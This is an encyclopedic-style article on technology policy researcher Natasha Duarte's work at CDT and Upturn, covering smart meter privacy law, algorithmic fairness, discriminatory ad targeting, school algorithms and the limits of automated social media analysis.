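# Natasha Duarte: career and work at the Center for Democracy and Technology and Upturn

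## Education and early legal writing, to 2016

Natasha Duarte is a technology policy researcher in the United States who trained first as a journalist and then as a lawyer. She is a senior project director at Upturn, a nonprofit in Washington, D.C., that does research and advocacy on equity and justice in the design, governance and use of technology. According to Upturn, she leads its housing work. From 2016 until about the end of 2019 she worked at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), another Washington nonprofit, which presses companies and lawmakers for online privacy, free expression and tighter legal limits on government surveillance.

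Much of her work concerns automated decision systems, software that scores, ranks or sorts people or their writing to make or guide decisions about them. It also draws on disparate impact, a concept from US civil rights law that describes practices that look neutral but disproportionately harm a protected group without adequate justification. Her earliest legal writing, though, is mostly about police, phone companies and the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and seizures.

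Duarte earned a B.A. in journalism from the University of North Carolina (UNC) in 2011. She wrote and edited for the campus newspaper, The Daily Tar Heel, and for Blue & White Magazine, according to the UNC Hussman School of Journalism and Media's page for its *Start Here / Never Stop Podcast*. Student journalism drew her to media law, by her own account in *Natasha Duarte*, an intern biography on the website of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group in San Francisco. She worked as a legal assistant at a patent firm in Washington, then returned to UNC for a joint law degree (J.D.) and master's in mass communication, finishing both in 2016. During the program she founded the Media Law Society and served on the North Carolina Law Review's board of editors. The journalism school chose her as its outstanding master's graduate, as Trego reported in *Dual Degree Student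 Lands Privacy Job in Washington*.

She spent three summers at civil liberties groups. The first was at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) in 2013, according to its *Legal Intern* list, just after leaks had exposed the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. EFF sued the agency that summer on behalf of 19 organizations, led by a Los Angeles church. In *EFF Weeks 8-9*, written for UNC's media law blog, Duarte explained the lawsuit's argument that collecting a list of the numbers someone calls burdens the First Amendment right of association because the list identifies the groups that person belongs to.

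In 2014 Duarte clerked at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) in Washington. In *My EPIC Summer*, she described helping with a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission after Facebook disclosed users' data for psychological research. She also filed a public records request, and then an appeal, about an FBI biometric database and the phone apps officers use to identify people in the field by face, iris or fingerprint. She proposed and helped draft EPIC's brief in *Smith v. Obama*, another challenge to the phone records program. Thirty-three technical experts and legal scholars signed the brief. According to EPIC (2014), it urged the appeals court to adopt a new rule for communications records because technology had changed and the Supreme Court had just decided *Riley v. California*, a case about searching cell phones.

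In the third summer, 2015, Duarte worked at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in New York, opposing warrantless collection of phone location data and state laws that threatened online anonymity. She also drafted the ACLU's comments on biometric collection at border crossings. In *Media Law Student Working for ACLU in New York City* (2015), Duarte said she was interested in how surveillance "disparately impacts minority and low-income communities". That interest is closer to her later work than anything in the law review article she had published two months earlier.

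### The smart meter article

The North Carolina Law Review published Duarte's article *The Home Out of Context* in May 2015. In it, she extended the EPIC brief's reasoning about telephones to electricity meters.

She began with the data that smart meters collect. An older meter gives the utility one total a month, while a smart meter sends readings as often as every fifteen minutes, up to 3,000 a month for each household. An analyst can use these readings to work out when the residents go to bed and get up, how many of them there are, and when they are away. Newer appliances also draw power in recognizable patterns, called load signatures, so the analyst can tell which appliance ran and for how long. In a 2012 German study, researchers worked out which television programs a household was watching. Few customers had much say in whether they got a smart meter, since utilities typically announced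 the installation and sent someone to do it. Some states let people opt out, sometimes for a fee.

Some of this depends on how often the meter reports. Duarte first described the data as minute-by-minute but later cited a fifteen-minute interval, or 96 readings a day and roughly 2,900 a month. She gave no interval for the German meters. Readings every fifteen minutes should reveal bedtimes and absences but probably not a particular television program, so her most vivid example may not apply to many of the meters then on American houses.

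Police ordinarily need a warrant to search a home. But under the third-party doctrine, information that a person gives to a company generally loses Fourth Amendment protection. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *United States v. Miller* (1976), on bank records, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), on the numbers a person dials. A meter sends its readings to the utility, so police can seek them from the utility without a warrant.

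Courts had already accepted that step for ordinary power records, usually in marijuana cases, and Duarte reviewed those cases. In *Idaho v. Kluss* (1993), a narcotics officer obtained records of a man's electricity use without a warrant, then used the fact that it was higher than the previous residents' to get a warrant for the house. In *United States v. McIntyre* (2011), a federal appeals court acknowledged that power records can reveal what happens inside a home but declined to protect them. The investigator in that case had relied on a spike in usage that later proved to be an error. In *United States v. Golden Valley Electric Association* (2012), the utility resisted a subpoena, citing its confidentiality policy, and lost. The judges reasoned that customers do not own the company's records.

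These results seem hard to reconcile with *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), where the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they point a thermal imager at a house from outside. McIntyre's lawyers made that comparison, but the court answered that the police in *Kyllo* had used a device, whereas here they had asked a company for information. Duarte argued that police learn much the same facts about the home either way.

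She called the underlying view of privacy binary, meaning that it treats information as private only while it is secret and as public once it is shared with anybody. She contrasted this view with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that every setting has its own norms about where information should go. These norms depend on who sends and receives the information, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a household lets its utility have meter readings for billing and for managing electricity use. If the utility gives the readings to the police, it breaks the terms on which it received them, even though they were never secret.

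Police may search an arrested person's pockets without a warrant, including the contents of a cigarette pack. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously refused to extend this power to the data on an arrested person's phone. Duarte built on two principles from the decision. The first is that digital records stored together in bulk reveal far more than each would alone; Chief Justice John Roberts compared searching a phone to searching a house. The second, which she thought more important, is that a person can have reduced privacy without having none. For example, arrested people cannot object when an officer opens a cigarette pack they are carrying, but they keep a privacy interest in the data on their phones.

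Both principles apply to the smart meter. It collects thousands of readings about the inside of the home, and the customer has exposed them to only one company for a limited purpose. Duarte concluded that the third-party doctrine is incompatible with *Riley* and that the Supreme Court should overturn the doctrine. She predicted that *Riley* would "inevitably" end it.

The step from *Riley* to that conclusion is weak. Everyone in *Riley* accepted that looking through a phone is a search and argued over whether the police needed a warrant. The third-party doctrine concerns whether a search took place at all, a kind of question the justices said in a footnote they were not deciding. Duarte acknowledged this but replied that the reasoning in *Riley* undercuts the doctrine's assumptions. That is fair, but a court can accept the reasoning and still keep the doctrine for other records. Her evidence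 of what customers expect is also thin, consisting mainly of one cooperative's confidentiality policy, California's reporting rules, and the reaction to news that a San Diego utility had disclosed 4,062 customers' records under legal process in 2012.

### How the argument fared in later cases

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain a phone company's records of which cell towers a phone has used. The official syllabus of *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) restates why the third-party doctrine did not apply in *Carpenter*. Location records are far more revealing than dialed numbers or bank records, and people do not "share" them in any ordinary sense, because modern life more or less requires a phone. This is close to Duarte's reasoning about context, but she had argued for abandoning the doctrine, while the justices distinguished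 *Smith* and *Miller* without overruling them.

Two months later a federal appeals court ruled on smart meters themselves. Residents of Naperville, Illinois, had sued to stop their city from installing the meters. In 2013 a trial judge ruled against them, reasoning that they consented to the monitoring by sending their data to the utility. Duarte had objected that this treats knowing about the collection as agreeing to it, which is odd when the residents are suing to prevent it. The appeals court reached the same conclusion about consent. In a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the judges wrote that "a choice to share data imposed by fiat is no choice at all", and they doubted that *Smith* and *Miller* apply to home electricity data.

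The residents still lost in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018). The Seventh Circuit held that the city's data collection was a search, but a reasonable one, given the government's interests in the program and the residents' diminished interest in privacy. EFF still called the opinion a landmark because it recognized the collection as a search. A commentator at Lawfare pointed out how far that holding departs from older law, under which anyone who deals with you may record their own side of the dealing. On that view, the utility was only measuring electricity it had delivered. This is a good reason to let a utility keep billing records but a weaker reason to let the police read them, and Duarte's subject was police access.

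*Naperville* leaves Duarte's subject largely unresolved, for two reasons that emerge from Franklin (2021), *The Fourth Amendment in Your Shower*, a critique in the same law review. The first is that the city owns Naperville's utility, so the government collected the data directly and not through a third party. Franklin wrote that the third-party doctrine would have become relevant if a private company had supplied the power. The second is that the judges found the search reasonable partly because the city did not aim to prosecute anyone and had promised not to give the data to outsiders without a warrant. A detective who wants a suspect's readings does aim to prosecute. Franklin still thought the judges were too lenient with the city, since the meters reported every fifteen minutes, the utility stored the results for three years, and residents could not opt out. Her proposed rule would forbid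 government access to detailed, identifiable readings without a warrant or consent. Franklin also borrowed Duarte's phrase "an encouraging step" toward contextual privacy, but applied it to earlier cases on GPS tracking, whereas Duarte had written it about *Riley*.

The Supreme Court returned to the third-party doctrine in *Chatrie* on June 29, 2026. Police investigating the robbery of a Virginia credit union had used a geofence warrant, which ordered Google to produce data on every phone within 150 meters of the building around the time of the crime. The data came from Location History, a Google service that logs a phone's position about every two minutes. The government argued that Okello Chatrie had given up his privacy by authorizing Google to collect it. The Court rejected this argument and held that the police had conducted a search. According to Macdonald (2026) in *The Supreme Court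 just limited police access to your phone's location trail*, the vote was 6–3 and the ruling does not ban police access to such data.

In its decision, the U.S. Supreme Court compared location logs with emails, photographs and calendars, which people reasonably regard as their own even when the files are stored on Google's servers. Duarte had raised this issue in her 2015 article, complaining that the law might protect a file on a hard drive but not the same file in the cloud. She had also relied on the idea that data becomes sensitive in bulk, but the Court held that even a short stretch of location data counts.

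She has so far been right about the law's direction but wrong that the doctrine would collapse. The Court has twice declined to apply it to phone location data, which it still distinguishes from bank records and dialed numbers. Neither decision dealt with electricity. Under the Court's test of whether people truly share their data, there would be a strong case for protecting smart meter readings, since hardly anyone can live without power. It is harder to say whether a court would find them as revealing as a map of someone's movements, which may depend on how detailed the readings are.

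### The master's thesis

Duarte's thesis, *Hot People: Automated Profiling, Pre-Crime Investigation, and the Fourth Amendment*, applied the Fourth Amendment to law enforcement's use of big data to identify people at risk of committing crimes. Upturn describes it as a thesis on predictive policing technologies. It is the closest of her student work to the subject of automated decision systems, because the software it examines sorts people for police attention before any particular crime has occurred. She defended it the month before she graduated. Trego reported that by then she had a job lined up as CDT's Ron Plesser Fellow, working on consumer privacy and government surveillance.

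## Privacy, data and algorithmic fairness at CDT, 2016 to 2019

Duarte worked at CDT from September 2016 to November 2019 and left as a senior policy analyst, according to The Org, a staff directory. A biography from her CDT years on the Family Online Safety Institute's website describes her as a policy analyst working on privacy legislation, fairness in algorithmic decisions, and protection from excessive surveillance. Upturn credits her with reports on government surveillance, online content moderation, mobile health apps and K-12 education.

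It is not always clear which parts of CDT's work were Duarte's. The health app report, *HealGorithms* (2018), lists only her colleague Michelle De Mooy as its author, so Duarte presumably helped without a byline, unless Upturn means another report. According to *Report examines unintentional bias of the mobile health industry*, a summary by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, *HealGorithms* argued that the apps could give more people access to health services, but that biased data and algorithms might make them less effective, especially for marginalized communities.

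### The Digital Decisions project

CDT's main project on algorithmic fairness began before Duarte joined. CDT's *Digital Decisions Project Description* (2015) lists Ali Lange as the contact. In August 2017 CDT released an interactive tool for the engineers and product managers who build automated decision systems. The launch announcement, reposted in The Living Library's *Digital Decisions Tool*, called these engineers and managers "the first line of defense" against unfair outcomes. A longer explanatory text, CDT's *Digital Decisions* (2018), has no byline, so it is safer to attribute its views to CDT than to Duarte.

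CDT used hiring as an example of how bias gets into a model. A company first has to define a good hire, and to save the expense of replacing staff, it may choose a definition based on how long people stay. The model's designers then choose facts about applicants that predict staying. If employees who live close to work tend to stay longer, a model that uses this pattern will give lower scores to people from rural areas, even though nobody intended to exclude them. Evolv, an analytics company, left commuting data out of its hiring model because it feared a discriminatory effect.

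The training data can cause unfair results even if the goal is sensible. A model trained on a company's past hires may reproduce its past prejudices. Data can also leave people out. Boston released a phone app, StreetBump, that reported potholes to the city automatically, but fewer people in lower-income neighborhoods had smartphones, so the app underreported the potholes there. Deleting race from the data does not solve the problem, because other facts can stand in for it. At least one tool for predicting reoffending includes a question about whether an arrested person has had a parent in prison. Black Americans are more likely to answer yes, since police arrest them and courts imprison them at higher rates.

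The tool's testing questions for developers cover whether errors fall evenly across groups and whether they are the same kind of error. The second check matters because a hiring model could be wrong equally often about two groups while wrongly rejecting people from one and wrongly accepting people from the other. For systems already in use, the questions cover whether people can appeal a decision or report unfair treatment. *Digital Decisions* describes credit card companies that score visitors to their websites from browsing data and use the score to choose which interest rates to advertise. The visitors can't appeal or report unfair treatment because they don't know they have a score.

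These are good questions, but a developer can answer them badly and still release the product. The copy of the tool's questions in *So You Want to Build an Ethical Algorithm* tells developers to fix errors by changing their variables or data, but it sets no limit on the acceptable gap between groups.

More broadly, CDT recommended judging fairness by results as well as process, giving people a plain explanation of decisions about them, and keeping records that allow an audit. It did not want to make companies publish their code or data, arguing that this could expose trade secrets and that most people could not interpret the material. For systems that nobody can fully explain, it proposed a standard of "reliability", under which designers state the results they expect and monitor departures from them.

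This last proposal is the weakest, because a model that rejects rural applicants every time is perfectly reliable. CDT compared the standard to the way the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) holds companies to their own promises, but admitted that the FTC's approach had "plenty of shortcomings". Three months later, CDT told the FTC that enforcing privacy promises had not protected people enough.

### Discriminatory advertising

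Duarte stated her own position most clearly in CDT's August 2018 comments to the FTC, which she alone signed. The agency was about to hold hearings on algorithms and consumer protection, and she asked it to treat some targeted advertising as an unfair trade practice, whether or not the advertiser meant to discriminate.

Her main example was Facebook. In 2016 the company let advertisers include or exclude users by "ethnic affinity", a category it inferred from their behavior. The news organization ProPublica used this to place housing ads that excluded Black, Hispanic and Asian American audiences. Facebook said it would detect housing, job and credit ads and disable the category for them, but a year later ProPublica was again able to place discriminatory housing ads. In July 2018 Facebook settled with Washington State and agreed to remove exclusion categories that directly describe protected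 groups, such as "Chinese people". The settlement did not make Facebook responsible for categories such as "Chinese literature", which an advertiser could use to much the same effect.

Duarte used a study by Till Speicher and colleagues to show how well such substitutes can work. On Facebook, 89 percent of the audience for BlackNews.com had an African American affinity, compared with 16 percent of the reference population. Speicher and colleagues also examined "lookalike audiences". An advertiser uploads a list of customers, and Facebook's software finds other users who resemble them. If the list has few Black customers, the new audience will probably include few Black users. The advertiser may never find out, because it may have no data on race.

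In a 2015 experiment, researchers created 1,000 simulated Google users with identical browsing histories, half marked male and half female. Google showed ads for executive jobs paying over $200,000 to the male group 1,852 times and to the female group 318 times. Duarte pointed out that the researchers had not established whether the advertiser, Google's algorithm or something else caused the difference.

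Facebook defended job ads aimed at younger people by arguing that showing different ads to different age groups need not be discriminatory if the employer's recruitment is inclusive overall. Duarte did not dispute the principle, but objected that outsiders cannot see enough of a campaign to check whether the recruitment is inclusive.

Her comments also covered advertisers that target vulnerable people. Lead generators show ads to people who search for phrases like "need money to pay rent", collect their details, and sell those details to payday lenders. On this topic she drew on research by Upturn, her next employer.

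Duarte's legal argument rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair practices. An unfair practice must cause an injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and Duarte argued that people cannot avoid targeting they cannot see. She wanted the agency to use civil rights laws, including their disparate impact standards, as a guide to what is unfair, and to protect groups those laws may not list, such as people in poor health or financial trouble. She quoted the provision that lets the FTC consider established public policies as evidence, but left out the next sentence, which bars the agency from using such policies as the primary basis for finding a practice unfair. So the FTC would have had to prove the injury in each case, and civil rights law could only support the finding. Her examples of hidden exclusion from housing and jobs would help prove injury, but it can be hard to tell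 which company caused the harm, as the $200,000 job ads show.

Others urged the FTC to hold back. The Center for Data Innovation (2018) told the agency there is an "inherent tension between regulators and innovators" and asked it to protect consumers without undermining incentives to innovate. *FTC Hearings Exploring Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Predictive Analytics* (Cook, Bravo and colleagues, 2018) reports that panelists at the hearings that November generally agreed that new regulations would be premature. That doesn't really answer Duarte, who had asked the FTC to enforce an existing law case by case.

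In Upturn's comments to the FTC, *How algorithmic decision tools impact consumer welfare*, Bogen, Rieke and Masuga put more of the responsibility on the platforms. They argued that advertising algorithms can contribute to discrimination independently of the advertiser's choices. They wanted platforms to open all ads and targeting criteria to public scrutiny, which would have partly solved the problem Duarte had raised about job ads.

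### The federal privacy draft

In December 2018 CDT published a draft national privacy law that would have let the FTC write rules against ad targeting likely to cause unlawful discrimination. Joseph Jerome and Michelle Richardson signed the comments CDT sent the FTC that month to explain the draft. Duarte did not sign them, but they cited her August comments on discriminatory advertising.

American privacy protection relied heavily on notice and consent, in which a company publishes a policy and the customer clicks to accept it. CDT thought that even careful people could not protect themselves this way. Its draft instead barred companies from using certain kinds of data, including biometrics, precise location, health information, and microphone and camera recordings, unless the product needed them. A flashlight app, for example, could no longer collect its users' precise location, even if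 they checked a consent box. The draft made narrow exceptions, such as for security and for research in the public interest. This approach is close to the contextual view of privacy in Duarte's smart meter article. The draft also gave people rights to see, delete and transfer their data, and in some cases to correct it.

The draft drew criticism because it would have overridden California's new privacy act and an Illinois law that requires consent before companies collect biometric data, as The Intercept (2019) reported. The Intercept also reported that Amazon, Verizon and Google each gave CDT more than $200,000. Jeff Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy, a group that opposed overriding state laws, called such money "basically lobbying dollars". CDT's Brian Wesolowski replied that its bill was stronger than California's and that it kept clear lines between funding and policy positions.

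Wesolowski was right about the sensitive categories, where the draft would have banned many uses outright. His claim was weaker for ordinary data such as shopping histories. Californians were about to gain a right to stop companies from selling it, and the closest provision in CDT's draft was a registry for opting out of data brokers. The Intercept overstated the difference in enforcement when it wrote that California let consumers sue, while CDT merely asked companies to respond to complaints within 30 days. California's right to sue covered only data breaches, and CDT's draft also provided for fines and for enforcement by the FTC and state attorneys general. Illinois residents had more to lose, because they could already sue over misuse of their biometric data.

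The draft never became law. Kerry, Morris and colleagues (2020) reported in *Bridging the gaps* that comprehensive privacy legislation appeared stalled in Congress by June 2020. In 2024, a new version of a House bill, the American Privacy Rights Act, dropped key fairness protections, according to MacCleery (2024) in *US Congress Must Restore Fairness Protections to Privacy Bill*. In 2025, CDT was still answering a House working group's questions about what a federal law should contain (CDT, 2025). Meanwhile, states have continued to work on their own privacy laws. In April 2026, Delaware legislators heard testimony on a bill to expand the state's privacy law, including people's rights over profiling (EPIC, 2026).

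### Algorithms in schools

Duarte wrote her last major report for CDT, *Algorithmic Systems in Education* (2019), with Hannah Quay-de la Vallee, a senior technologist there. The report applied the Digital Decisions approach to public schools, which were starting to use software to assign students to schools, predict who might drop out, and look for threats of violence.

School assignment shows why the choice of goal matters. Families rank the schools they want, and an algorithm matches students to schools using those rankings, each school's priorities and the number of seats. Someone has to set those priorities, and Quay-de la Vallee and Duarte asked how far students should have to travel, whether a district should aim for diversity, and whether a student's finances should count. They called these "questions of policy, not math" in a passage that the news site InsideSources quoted. San Francisco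 adopted an assignment algorithm in 2011 partly to integrate its classrooms, but by 2018 its schools had become less diverse. An algorithm can match students correctly and still leave a district further from its goal, because the result also depends on where families apply.

The matching rule can also favor some parents over others. InsideSources cited a 2018 study by the Center for American Progress, a think tank, which found that some affluent parents misstate their first choice to improve their odds. This works when a school first admits the children who ranked it first, since a family that lists a popular school first and doesn't get in may find its second choice full. Under another rule, deferred acceptance, schools hold places only provisionally until the matching ends, so ranking schools honestly doesn't hurt a family's chances. A district that picks the first kind of rule favors parents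 with time to learn how to rank schools strategically, probably without meaning to.

The report made four main recommendations, according to the CDT summary reproduced in *New Student Privacy Report Gives Guidance on Algorithms in K-12 Education* (Price, 2019). Districts and their suppliers should assess a system's likely effects and document its intended use, involve students and parents early, examine the input data for bias, and give later users guidance on the system's proper uses and limits. According to InsideSources, the report also advised auditing systems regularly and keeping humans involved in decisions. CDT later taught similar advice in a nine-step online course that includes a step on "accountability and redress".

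Later evidence from Wisconsin supports the advice on audits but raises doubts about relying on human judgment. The state uses test scores, disciplinary records, lunch price status and race to predict which students will drop out. Privacy International's *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts* summarizes an investigation by the news site The Markup and a university study. The rate of false alarms was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students. The system had not improved graduation outcomes for the students it labeled high risk. The Markup also found that the system may be giving teachers a worse impression of students, especially students of color. If so, the teachers who are supposed to catch the system's mistakes may already be influenced by them.

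Quay-de la Vallee and Duarte were most critical of software that scans students' social media for signs of violence, a kind of analysis whose limits Duarte had examined in a 2017 paper. School shootings are so rare that there are few examples to learn from, and even an accurate program would mostly flag harmless students. Suppose one student in a school system of 100,000 is planning an attack, and the software catches that student while wrongly flagging only 1 percent of the rest. The school system would have to investigate about 1,000 innocent students.

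A false alarm can also follow a student after the school has cleared her if her records still show that she was once a safety concern. In August 2019 Florida launched a database that combined students' social media information with data from police and social services. The launch was eight months late and, according to the report, left privacy questions unresolved. Quay-de la Vallee and Duarte worried that students who know the school is watching will avoid political organizing or talking about their mental health. They thought monitoring outside school hours could violate the First Amendment, and they strongly warned schools against using algorithms to look for safety threats in students' accounts.

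## The 2017 paper on automated analysis of social media

In November 2017, CDT published *Mixed Messages?*, a paper by Duarte, Emma Llansó and Anna Loup on programs that analyze the text of social media posts. The paper explained much of what can go wrong with such software. Llansó, a CDT colleague, was directing its Free Expression Project by 2021.

Politicians were asking social media companies to find and remove hate speech, terrorist propaganda and disinformation, and some officials wanted to mine posts for police work and immigration decisions. In *Mixed Messages?*, Duarte, Llansó and Loup cautioned against relying on software "to decide who gets to speak, who gets admitted into the country". They thought policymakers wrongly assumed that software could read millions of posts as carefully as a person can read a few.

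Duarte and colleagues presented the work in February 2018 at the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, whose proceedings include only a one-page abstract of it. They aimed the conference version at technical experts because they wanted those experts to explain the limits of these tools to policymakers. CDT's version was for policymakers and included questions to ask about any tool before adopting it.

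### How a text classifier worked

The paper is about natural language processing (NLP), the use of computers to analyze or produce human language. It focuses on text classifiers, which are programs that assign a text to a category, such as "hate speech" or "not hate speech".

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, built a typical program for detecting hate speech. They collected tweets containing words from a list of hate speech terms, and crowd workers sorted a sample into hate speech, merely offensive language, and neither. The researchers then trained the program on these labeled tweets. During training, the program adjusts the weight it gives to features of the text, such as particular words and phrases, until its labels match the human ones as closely as possible.

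To test a classifier, developers hold back some of the labeled posts and count how often the program chooses the same label as the people who labeled them. A good score shows that the program can match their labels on similar posts, but not that those labels were right or that the program will work on other kinds of posts. If the developers collected their examples with a list of words, hateful posts that avoid those words may be missing from the test.

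### Five limits

The 2018 conference abstract of CDT's *Mixed Messages?* lists five limits of automated social media analysis. One is that a classifier works best on the kind of writing it was trained on. *Social Media Monitoring*, a report on the Department of Homeland Security by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cites research in which tools that judged the mood of one kind of text did poorly on another. It also describes an American police department that searched social media for bomb threats and found people praising "bomb" pizza. The department used a simple keyword search, but a classifier trained on real bomb threats might also misread such posts.

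Classifiers are also likely to be less accurate for minority groups, whose writing is scarce in the training data. The best-known example comes from *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (Blodgett and O'Connor, 2017), which tested tools that identify the language of a tweet. One tool classed tweets such as "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!!" as Danish, with 99.9 percent confidence. Identifying the language is often the first step in automated analysis, so a program that takes a post for Danish may discard it or pass it to the wrong classifier. Duarte later used this example in a letter to Congress but mistakenly wrote "99.9% accuracy", when the figure was the tool's confidence in a wrong answer.

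Most of the available tools worked only on English, a serious drawback for screening immigrants. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, includes the paper's abstract with reports about a Facebook translation that turned "good morning" into "attack them" and led to an arrest.

A classifier also needs a clear, consistent definition of what it should detect, and political debates about "extremism" or "fake news" rarely produce one. If labelers have different ideas of hate speech, the program learns an unintended mix of their opinions.

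Even with a definition, the tools' accuracy was modest. Citing the paper and other studies, the Brennan Center put the highest accuracy at around 80 percent and the usual range for top-rated tools at 70 to 75 percent. "Accuracy" here means agreement with a human labeler, who may be mistaken or may see the post differently. The Brennan Center concluded that these tools would misinterpret 20 to 30 percent of posts, but the error rate in practice depends on which posts a tool analyzes, and a disagreement with one labeler isn't always an error.

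Later work supports the concern about human disagreement. According to Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, models that looked nearly perfect on standard tests did much worse once researchers accounted for disagreement among labelers. Accuracy at labeling misinformation, for instance, was 62 percent. The paper calls for clear definitions, but giving labelers a more precise one may not fix this, because they may suppress their own views to provide the "right" answer. A company that wants to enforce its rule consistently may accept that, but people who disagree about what counts as hateful will still disagree with the rule.

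Duarte and her co-authors also found that text filters are easy to evade and far worse than people at working out what a text means. Because of evasion, test scores overstate how well a filter will work, since developers test it on posts written before people had that filter to get around.

### What a flag is worth

The paper recommended that people review the posts a tool flags, to avoid removing too much legitimate speech. This review matters even if a tool is better than the ones available in 2017.

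If 1 percent of 1,000,000 posts are violent threats, and a tool correctly classifies 90 percent of threats and 90 percent of harmless posts, it will flag 9,000 of the 10,000 threats. It will also wrongly flag 99,000 of the 990,000 harmless posts, so only about 8 percent of the 108,000 flagged posts will be threats. If the tool wrongly flagged only 1 percent of harmless posts, nearly half of its flags would be correct. Duarte later raised the same problem of false flags about software that looks for school shooters.

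The tool in this example is 90 percent accurate overall, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99 percent accurate. Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó made the same point about terrorist propaganda in *Do You See What I See?* (2021), CDT's follow-up report on images, audio and video. They noted that such propaganda is so rare that a program could be "accurate" 99.9 percent of the time by labeling everything "not extreme". They recommended using precision and recall instead of accuracy. Precision is the share of flags that are correct (8 percent here), and recall is the share of real threats that the tool finds (90 percent).

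In the same example, the tool would save reviewers time. At 30 seconds per post, reading all million posts would take about 8,300 hours, while reading only the flagged ones would take 900. Reviewers who see only flagged posts can correct false alarms, but they will never find the 1,000 threats the tool missed. They can also misread posts. According to the Brennan Center, DHS agents in Los Angeles turned away a British traveler in 2012 because he had tweeted that he was going to "destroy America", which was slang for partying.

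### The "extreme vetting" plan

The paper had an immediate use. In June 2017 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a part of DHS, set out its objectives for an "Extreme Vetting Initiative". ICE wanted a contractor to search social media, blogs and academic websites and automatically generate 10,000 investigative leads a year. According to CDT's *DHS Visa Lifecycle Vetting Initiative* (2018), a letter Duarte wrote to Congress, the system was supposed to estimate each applicant's "probability of becoming a positively contributing member of society" and to judge whether people intended to commit crimes or terrorist acts.

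On November 16, 2017, 54 technology experts wrote to DHS that no computational method could reliably or objectively assess the traits ICE wanted to measure. CDT joined 55 other organizations in a second letter the same day. Legal scholars at Georgetown and the Brennan Center organized the letters, according to Biddle's article in The Intercept, *Trump's "extreme-vetting" software will discriminate against immigrants* (2017). The statistician Kristian Lum, who signed the experts' letter, told Biddle that innocent people would suffer from the tool's false alarms.

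Duarte published a post on CDT's website that day titled *Automated "Extreme Vetting" Won't Work and Will Be Discriminatory*. In March 2018, after DHS announced it was going ahead, she wrote to twelve members of the House Committee on Homeland Security, citing *Mixed Messages?*. Her strongest argument was that developers can't train a reliable program to recognize a positive contribution to society because nobody has an objective or legal definition of one. The wording came from President Trump's first travel ban order, which he had since rescinded.

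The target of 10,000 leads makes the problem worse. A contractor with a quota has to keep flagging people until it reaches the number, however few of them are dangerous. In earlier trials, DHS had screened 12,000 refugee applicants and 1,500 applicants for other immigration benefits, and found social media helpful in only "a small number of cases", the Brennan Center reported. DHS often couldn't tell whether an account belonged to the applicant.

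DHS dropped its request for machine learning in May 2018 after widespread outrage, according to Lawfare. So many critics were involved that it's hard to say how much Duarte's work contributed. That August, DHS awarded General Dynamics a $113 million labor contract for the vetting instead. Some of the objections in Duarte's letter had little to do with software, such as her warning that immigrants and the people who talk to them would censor themselves if they knew the government was reading. They have much the same reason to censor themselves when a contractor's employees do the reading.

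Automated screening had returned by 2025, when CDT reported in a newsletter that US Citizenship and Immigration Services planned to screen social media in millions of immigration cases, and that the State Department was using AI to look for visa holders who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. CDT's Kate Ruane objected that error-prone tools would wrongly categorize some people's views as violent or antisemitic. "Appears to support" is a slightly clearer criterion than "positively contributing", but a program must still infer what a person meant.

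### The paper's reception and later evidence

In Europe, the law professor Korff (2018) quoted the paper in *General monitoring of communications in order to block "undesirable" Internet content* to argue against a proposed EU copyright law that would have pushed websites to filter uploads. Korff considered filters "inherently inappropriate" for deciding whether something is hate speech or incitement. This goes further than Duarte and her co-authors, who objected to using the tools without safeguards. Their evidence was also about text classifiers, whereas a copyright filter mainly has to recognize works already on file. Korff's stronger point was that such a filter cannot reliably tell whether someone is using a song for parody.

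CDT's 2021 report separated these tasks. Shenkman and colleagues found matching tools generally well suited to known images and videos, especially ones that people keep posting. Tools that predict whether new material is harmful had much the same weaknesses as the text classifiers of 2017, including bias, poor handling of context and vulnerability to evasion. The researchers added that it is hard to explain how a large neural network reached its decision. They concluded that the law should never require automated filtering.

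During the pandemic, companies sent their moderators home and relied more on software. Removals rose sharply, but the software correctly detected a much smaller amount of questionable content. The number of removals is therefore a poor measure of success, because a company can remove too much acceptable content while missing content it should remove.

Large language models have since eased some of the limits described in the 2017 paper. They learn from an enormous range of writing and can follow instructions in plain language, so a company no longer has to label thousands of examples each time it changes a rule. In *Alignment Inertia* (2026), for example, researchers gave a model either a permissive policy, under which it should remove only posts that explicitly dehumanize people, or a strict one, under which it should remove any slur "regardless of intent". Both are clearer than most of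 the definitions Duarte and her co-authors complained about. The model can ignore intent under the strict policy, but the permissive one allows slurs used "without dehumanizing intent", so the model has to judge intent, which the 2017 tools couldn't do.

That judgment is still difficult for models. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested them on slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed. For one slur, some model families agreed with human annotators less often than chance. Even systems that recognized reclaimed uses fairly accurately tended to treat them as hateful or toxic. A current language model would probably not mistake the tweet about the phone for Danish. The bias now seems to come later, when a system interprets the slang correctly but still removes the post.

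Better technology hasn't made decisions consistent either. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024), Gomez, Machado and colleagues, who called the CDT paper a useful summary, trained language models to detect toxic posts and varied only the random number that sets a model's starting point. Changing that number could change the decision for about 30 percent of posts. The models sometimes disagreed even about posts on which every human annotator agreed, so human disagreement can't fully explain the variation. Decisions were also more arbitrary for posts mentioning LGBTQ topics than for posts tagged as misogynistic or misandrist. The models were relatively small, and a company that uses a single large one won't see this variation, but its users will still be subject to the results of one random starting point.

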